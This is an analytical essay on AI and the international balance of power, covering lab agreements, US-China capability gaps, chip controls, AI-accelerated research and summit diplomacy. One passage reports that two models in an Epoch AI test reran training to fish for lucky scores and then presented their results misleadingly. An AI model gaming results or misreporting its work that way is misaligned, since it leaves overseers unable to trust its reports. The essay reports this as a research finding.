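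These judgements are nearly fifty years old. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's political vision*, points out that Bull was assessing what was likely by the year 2000 and might not reach the same conclusions today. Humphreys thinks relations between companies, campaigners and other non-state groups now matter much more than Bull allowed. But he also cites Madeline Carr's finding that states remain the key mechanism for governing cyberspace, even though private American organisations have a privileged role there.

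Sceptics tend to miss Humphreys's point that Bull worried less about states disappearing than about the society among them decaying. Governments could keep complete control of their AI companies and still use them to race each other.

### Agreements among laboratories

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such an agreement would cover the development of AI as well as its release, so it could restrain frontier AI more directly than most government proposals.

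OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company could then meet the limit while building a more capable agent. The two rivals exchanged proposals and data within a week, faster than governments usually do, but did not agree on what to limit.

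American law may also make an agreement between AI companies risky. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which a sovereign state would not need, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

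The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has shown its authority more directly. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had reportedly demanded documents about incidents and safeguards. Later in October, Axios reported, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands show that the state can make the companies answer to it, but they have not yet changed what the companies build. The antitrust suit could make restraint harder, since the law it relies on is meant to preserve competition.

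Private groups have kept order among themselves before. The Hanseatic League, a medieval confederation of merchants and their towns around the Baltic and North Seas, could expel a member or boycott a foreign port. It declined as territorial states grew stronger. A league of AI laboratories would have weaker sanctions, because an expelled company could keep training its models, perhaps faster. The league also could not bind a new company founded by engineers who disliked the limits.

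OpenAI and Anthropic have an advantage over two rival states because they share a government. Washington could permit an agreement between them, make it binding and extend it to every American developer. It could not extend the agreement to Chinese developers without Beijing's cooperation, and American companies would be reluctant to stop at a limit that their Chinese competitors could ignore. Agreements among laboratories can start sooner than a treaty and give governments a tested standard to adopt, but a lasting one would depend on an understanding between the American and Chinese governments.

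## Can rivals catch up before an AI lead becomes decisive?

If American companies stopped at a limit that Chinese developers could ignore, the risk they took would depend on how far behind those developers are and how quickly they could catch up. The balance of power depends on the same two things. Under Bull's theory, one state can be well ahead as long as the others can still refuse its demands. Other states can therefore tolerate an AI lead that stays small or that they can close in time, but not one that grows faster than they can respond.

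### When a lead settles and when it runs away

A simple model separates these cases. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's, so that *x* is 0 when they are equal and about 0.7 when the leader is twice as capable. Suppose the gap changes over time like this:

d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) − δ*x*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the leader and the follower would improve through their own work, and δ is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by imitation. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so imitation speeds up as the gap widens, until it offsets the leader's faster progress from its own work. The gap then stays at (*a* − *b*)/δ.

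Suppose *a* − *b* is 0.4 a year. If δ is 0.8, *x* settles at 0.5, and the leader ends up about 1.65 times as capable as the follower. If δ is 0.1, *x* settles at 4, and the leader ends up about 55 times as capable. The gap is larger in the second case because the follower copies the leader more slowly, not because the leader improves faster.

In this version the gap always settles. A lead compounds only if being ahead helps the leader improve faster, for instance because its AI systems do some of its research. Suppose the leader's advantage changes from *a* − *b* to (*a* − *b*) + *kx*, where *k* measures how strongly the lead speeds up the leader's progress. The gap now settles only if δ is greater than *k*. If *k* is greater, the gap grows without limit.

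The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be if the two started equal.

| Case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast imitation (δ = 0.8) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| Slow imitation (δ = 0.1) | 1.5 | 4.8 | 13 | 55 |
| Fast imitation, but a stronger compounding effect (δ = 0.8, *k* = 1) | 1.6 | 31 | About 350,000 | Never |

These numbers are illustrative, and the last one is not meant literally, because capability is not a single quantity and some resource would run short long before the tenth year. The first column is more instructive because it shows that the three cases look almost the same after a year. A government that watched only the size of the gap could not tell a stable balance from the start of a runaway lead. It would also need to know how fast rivals copy and how much being ahead helps the leader.

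People usually measure AI leads in months, which can mislead because the gap in capability also depends on how fast AI is improving. A seven-month lead makes the leader about 3.4 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. The monthly rate is hypothetical, but the four-month rate has some basis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of the tasks frontier models could complete doubled about every four months. So a follower that stays seven months behind while everyone speeds up falls further behind in capability.

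### Fast followers and first movers

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that most confident advice on AI rests on a hidden assumption about how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when Washington imposed its controls on advanced chips. He and Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. They want Washington to plan for all eight "worlds" that the possible answers produce.

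People who expect fast followers to keep up point out that the first developer has to explore many dead ends, while the second already knows that the breakthrough is possible. Sullivan and Feldman list several ways to copy a breakthrough: spying, getting a model's files through theft or a leak, finding ways to train on older hardware, and training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. The leader also has to fund its research, and selling access to its best models to do so lets rivals study them.

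Those who expect a lasting first-mover advantage reply that a model is only the most visible part of the leader's assets, which also include chips, electricity, experienced engineers, unusual data and much unwritten practical knowledge. A rival that steals the model's files catches up at first, but soon falls behind again if it can't build the next one. In the formal model, theft reduces *x* once but doesn't change *b*.

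The two sides disagree most about superintelligence. Segal notes that many leaders of frontier laboratories think they could reach it in three to five years if larger models keep improving at a predictable rate. Some argue that once one developer's AI can improve itself, no rival will be able to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as an extreme case and do not assume it. But they think that in a world of superintelligence even a narrow lead could prove decisive, so a fast follower might still be too slow.

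### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

By some measures, the United States and China are nearly level in AI. Stanford University's annual AI report put Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, though it appeared in China Daily, which the Chinese state owns.

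The gap was much wider on a harder test. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

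Both kinds of result can be right. When a test is easy for all the leading models, their scores bunch near the top, and a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly is three points ahead of one that answers 94%, but it makes half as many mistakes. Chinese companies may also have concentrated on the everyday work that customers pay for. Osmonbekov quotes a co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, who found that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

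Estimates in months avoid the problem of bunched scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. It put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

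The browser maker Mozilla also put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the lag to as much as nine months. If capability doubled every four months, a lag of four to nine months would make the leader two to five times as capable as the follower. That is a real advantage, but it seems unlikely to be enough on its own to let the United States dictate to a country with China's army, industry and nuclear weapons.

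Open-weight models also matter to countries with no frontier developer. Such a country can run a Chinese model that is only a few months behind the frontier, but it could not build the next one, so keeping up would depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their models' weights.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but developers also have stronger models they have not released, which could make the true gap wider. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview two months before the public could buy a similar model, and Anthropic's own staff presumably had it even earlier. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but if American companies waited longer before release, the public gap could stay at six months while the real one grew to a year.

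### How capabilities spread

For years, developers learned much of what they knew from one another's papers. The attention mechanism, which large language models use to relay information between the words in a text, became the basis of the field after Google researchers described it in 2017. Ideas have also come from China. An analyst whom Osmonbekov quotes says that Chinese laboratories cut the complexity of the attention calculations by a factor of about ten because they had less computing power.

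American officials say the Chinese companies rely heavily on a more direct method, distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions, and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. They say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens their development times. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientists.

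Washington has an interest in this account, because it suggests that China would fall behind if American companies guarded their models better. If the account is even partly right, much of the imitation rate δ depends on access that the leader can restrict. Rivals cannot distil a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, but the company also earns nothing from customers for that model, so few companies could do this for long without government funding.

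The source of China's progress also matters for restraint. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capability China develops itself from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They think people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Copying can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it, because by then there is nothing left to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers owed half their present speed to American developers. If the Americans stopped and cut off that help entirely, a seven-month gap would take fourteen months to close.

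### What chip controls do

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China in order to lower *b*, the rate at which the follower improves by its own efforts. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74%. Chinese developers have had to use less capable chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and to get more out of each one.

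Chinese laboratories have improved efficiency enough that the controls clearly have not stopped them. The performance gap on general tests narrowed while the controls were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them. Efficiency gains also do not remain exclusive, since an American laboratory can adopt a Chinese method and run it on many more chips.

Sullivan and Feldman think the value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China developed a good alternative to American chips, the controls would become essentially useless. If Chinese companies were catching up mainly through distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, the controls would do less than if copying were hard, but could still delay them. Washington has not applied the controls very consistently, as its 2025 deal over Nvidia's H20 chip showed.

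Chips could become more important if AI systems do more of the research. A laboratory needs chips to run those systems as well as train them, so a country with several times as many chips could run several times as many artificial researchers. Chip controls, which Chinese engineers have so far had to work around, might then limit the size of China's research workforce. That would help preserve the American lead but give Beijing more reason to fear it.

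### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The fear that an AI lead will compound rests mainly on the idea that AI will automate AI research. AI already does much of the coding involved in that research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) reported that most people he met at frontier laboratories now wrote code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the success of such systems.

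The most detailed outside evidence also comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR staff estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

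METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, less than a year away.

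Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could already do the creative part of the work. It gave two models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5) 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips, without internet access. Each had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, and the new method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

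Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then presented their results misleadingly, so a human would have had to check everything they claimed.

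Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data but still did not fully match it. This is weak evidence for the first-mover side, because it suggests that knowing how a breakthrough works is not always enough to reproduce it. However, a human team with a copy of the paper might have done much better.

The test was small, with one research problem, one human method to match, and modest computing time by the standards of a frontier laboratory. It also examined whether AI could replace researchers, whereas METR was measuring how much AI helped them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents made progress on the parts of research that are easy to check but not on open-ended questions. Models also did poorly on tests of judgment in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues'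 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that when they were asked to design new evaluations for METR, they produced none that its staff considered useful.

AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do it alone. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 28 days, so the team works about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold. Choosing what to study and judging the results will limit how far a lead can compound unless AI becomes good at those tasks.

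The balance of power depends less on how much AI speeds up research in general than on how much faster a laboratory with a slightly better model can work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers an early clue. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If a few months' lead in models had that effect on all research, *k* would be large. But this was a pilot with a single task, and success at it was unusually easy to measure.

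Rivals can also use much of the same help. A Chinese laboratory can download Moonshot's models or use American ones through intermediaries. AI gives the leader an extra advantage only to the extent that its models are better than the best ones its followers can obtain. This is another reason unreleased models matter. A developer that uses a strong model internally before selling it has the benefit to itself for a while.

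Nobody yet knows whether *k* exceeds δ. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill think the debate over an explosion in AI progress rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and call for experiments. METR's findings suggest that *k* is no longer close to zero at Anthropic, but they do not show that Anthropic is pulling away, since other American companies have similar tools and Chinese models have stayed within several months of the frontier.

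### The Mythos jump

A sudden jump by one developer might upset a balance that steady progress would not. Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of such a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of cyber ability into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The jump was in turning known software flaws into working attacks.

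The model's advantage in finding new flaws was much less clear. In May, after its release, the number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations reported in their software was 262% above the 2025 average. But companies had also begun to spend much more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

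Anthropic's model was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over its closest competitor was probably closer to four months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's model broke the trend at all after accounting for its size and the time since the previous model, but agrees that it had crossed a threshold at which cyber capabilities became frightening.

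Later events support the view that rivals can catch up quickly. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, and by October a Chinese company had released a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The Chinese model's weights were public in November. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because its jump in capability seemed dangerous, but that jump gave the United States an advantage of only about half a year, at least in models of that class. By then Anthropic had released stronger models.

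Half a year's lead might still matter in cyberattacks, because a government with sole access to such a model could use it as soon as training finished, without having to manufacture anything. It could look for ways into a rival's power grid or military networks, and might keep that access after the rival had caught up. Anthropic used the interval to help organisations repair their software, but a state seeking dominance might have used it to break into its rivals' systems.

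### How long does balancing take?

The traditional ways of restoring a balance are slow.

| Response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Form an alliance | France and Russia, after Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890 | Almost 4 years |
| Match a new weapon | The Soviet atomic bomb, after the American one in 1945 | 4 years |
| Build an advanced chip plant | The Taiwanese company TSMC's first plant in Arizona, from announcement to production | More than 4 years |
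| Build a large power station | Two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, from the start of construction | About 10 years each |

If capability doubled every four months, it would double twelve times in four years and reach about 4,000 times its original level. A state that began building chip plants only once it saw that a lead was dangerous would almost certainly be too late. Power can be added faster, because gas plants and solar farms take much less time to build than nuclear reactors. China, which added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, is better placed than the United States to expand its power supply, but its shortage of advanced chips will be harder to fix.

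A state can respond faster with capabilities it already has. During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, China restricted rare earth exports within months. The Netherlands could stop supplying machines to chipmakers, nuclear powers could remind the leader of their arsenals, and a desperate government might attack the leader's data centres. Allies that have already agreed to share chips and models could help each other at once. All of these responses depend on preparation, so a state that relies on the balance of power has to start balancing before it knows whether the lead will become decisive.

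The leader also needs time to turn better AI into military power. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe, partly because it had few bombs and the Soviet army was already there. A country with much better AI would likewise need to build weapons and train its forces to use them before its lead made much difference on a battlefield. Rivals would therefore have longer to respond than the gap between models suggests, except in cyberattacks and perhaps in persuasion. AI that could also design and run the weapons factories would shorten this delay.

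On the public evidence, Chinese developers are close enough to keep the balance of power for now, mainly because they can still copy quickly. Their closeness limits how much either country can do for safety by itself. If the United States stopped while it was seven months ahead, it would have perhaps seven months before Chinese developers caught up, or up to fourteen if they lost a great deal of American help. Sullivan and Feldman think a United States with no close rival could slow down by itself more comfortably. But it would then be the kind of power Bull wanted a balance to prevent, and other countries could rely only on its promise to go slowly.

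Governments could manage this better if they could see whether a lead was beginning to compound. The best evidence would be internal records of how much AI speeds up each laboratory's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative on this point because it could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, but the redactions leave officials in Beijing to guess how fast the leading American laboratories are moving, and those officials have little reason to assume the pace is slow.

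## Has AI diplomacy done what diplomacy is for?

Since 2023 governments have met often to talk about frontier AI, and officials in Beijing can ask about American laboratories instead of relying entirely on guesswork. Bull gave diplomacy five functions: carrying messages, negotiating agreements, gathering information, reducing friction and symbolising the society of states. The meetings on AI have served some of these functions much better than others.

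Bull's definition of diplomacy could include companies. Kerr quotes it as covering states "and other entities with standing in world politics", provided they act through official agents and by peaceful means. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, and developers have made pledges at summits alongside governments.

### Three years of meetings

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
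|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials in Geneva | First official talks between the two on AI, with no joint statement |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Summit in Seoul | 16 companies made safety commitments |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima | Both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
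| 10–11 February 2025 | Summit in Paris | About 60 countries signed a statement, which the United States and Britain refused |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration |
| 14 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing | They discussed AI |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents |
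| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Talk of guardrails, without details |

The Geneva talks did not lead to a second round. American officials had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on their industry. More than two years passed before the two governments held another official dialogue on AI.

### Carrying messages

Bull noted that communication takes more than exchanging messages, because someone has to understand and interpret them. E-International Relations' *Is Hedley Bull’s Institution of Diplomacy Constitutive or Reflective of International Society?* quotes this remark. The agreement of September 2026 illustrates it well.

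Each government published its own account, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both. In the American text, the two countries agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese text, they can continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together against its misuse. It adds that "AI must be kept under human control".

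The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "AI" throughout its report of the same talks, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

This may be harmless, since officials on each side presumably know what the other side means. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. By that definition, the channel would not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a foreign hospital's computers. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again at Shenzhen but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

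The two governments had a similar problem in May. At the Beijing summit both claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity can help two leaders end a summit on good terms, but it is much less useful to a duty officer who has to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

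The channel, which the American side proposed under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, is still mostly a plan. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an AI agent from California breaks into the computers of the port of Shanghai, and Beijing at first thinks there is a 20% chance that the Americans did it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90% of real accidents, and that a deliberate attacker would send a false one 25% of the time. If a warning arrives, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 6%. If none arrives, the estimate becomes:

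(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 65%

The estimate rises because Beijing expects to hear from Washington after an accident. A missed warning is therefore more dangerous with a channel that usually works than with no channel. Warnings will fail to arrive if companies notice their accidents late or are slow to tell their own government, and nothing published about the agreement addresses that.

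The Cold War hotline shows what a channel like this can do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments set up a direct teletype line the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

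But a channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. The September agreement may help, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

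### Confidence-building, and why it is not arms control

Lonergan argues against judging the September agreement as arms control. It has no provisions for verification or enforcement, would not restrain innovation in either country and would leave the balance of AI power as it was. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to reduce the risk that an accident or misunderstanding leads to a conflict neither side wants.

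She thinks we can learn something about the prospects for AI from the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, though the rivalry and the technology are different. The European measures are especially instructive because they became stricter over time. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. An army massing near a border for an exercise can look like one about to invade, so advance notice was valuable even between enemies. In Stockholm in 1986, the states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period and let one another inspect suspicious activity, with no right of refusal.

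This is encouraging, because an arrangement that began without verification had some within eleven years. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, which probably explains more of the change than the earlier practice of sending notices.

The September agreement also sets no threshold as definite as 25,000 troops. Governments could set one for AI, such as any case in which an agent enters computers in another country without permission. Until they do, neither side can tell whether the other is keeping the agreement, so it will do little to build confidence.

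The United States and China may find it hard to agree on what counts as an AI security incident. Lonergan points out that China considers AI's security risks to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. If an American model helped Chinese users get around censorship, Beijing might therefore consider it a security incident while Washington considered it a normal product.

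### Negotiating agreements

Bull wrote that without negotiation, relations between political communities would consist only of "fleeting hostile encounters". He also believed talks went better in private, between professional diplomats who respected one another.

The American–Chinese talks on AI have at least been private. Before the September summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams discussed AI during consultations on trade. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, and it was the first under Trump.

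Giving the subject to these two men has some merit, because they meet regularly and have access to their leaders. But they are economic officials, and neither specializes in AI or arms control. Combining AI with trade also makes it easier to bargain away concerns about AI. A government that wants lower tariffs may decide not to press a complaint about an unsafe laboratory.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue and the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The leaders talked about AI there, and BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue met by the end of the month as planned. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.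 relations* (2026) includes Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks but mentions no session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods, and officials have not announced one.

The most specific result of Shenzhen comes from an interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that both leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement from either government mentions this agreement. In Xinhua's account, Xi makes the much more general point that AI must always remain under human control.

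Bessent's wording also changed as he spoke. He first referred to any military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally referred to launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the last. A person can also be "involved" in a decision by pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

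The Lima statement of November 2024 is much narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments put it in writing. Even a perfect version of either promise would govern only how armed forces use AI, so developers could still build the same systems.

At the Security Council in September, Amodei of Anthropic suggested a sequence for negotiations between governments. Roytburg reports that he wanted them to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have instead begun with an alert channel. This is easier because neither has to let the other check anything, but it postpones verification, which restraint on development depends on.

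### Who signed at the summits

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is still the strongest statement on frontier AI that the United States and China have both signed. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intentionally or not. At the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU also supported a separate statement on testing models before release, but China did not join it.

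Britain called this first meeting the "AI Safety Summit". In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China attended without signing. The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit", and its statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. US Vice President JD Vance warned delegates against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. It complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

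At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States went back to endorsing the summit declaration. At the same meeting, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both without much difficulty because the declaration was voluntary and much of it was about spreading AI's benefits.

More countries signed the declaration in Paris than at Bletchley, and more in New Delhi than in Paris, but the declarations gave less and less attention to the dangers of frontier systems. Hosts want a text that every important guest will sign, and after January 2025 the United States, one of the two most important guests, opposed anything that sounded like regulation. The change in the declarations therefore does not mean that governments had stopped worrying about those dangers.

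### Whether developers kept their pledges

Diplomacy came closest to restraining AI development at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable and to publish its plan before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Little else that came out of these meetings covers development as well as release.

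About a dozen of the twenty companies had published a safety framework by early 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the summit that served as the deadline, Microsoft two days before, and Amazon on the summit's first day. The timing suggests that the summit hurried them, though some would probably have written a framework eventually.

Others did less. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, had published nothing by the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

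Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and did not publish a safety report for about three weeks. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments named no one to judge such a dispute, so the matter ended there.

The promise not to build has weakened too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to stop training more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures, partly because its rivals were going ahead. We would expect this from the earlier model of two racers, because the Seoul commitments gave no company a way to check on the others.

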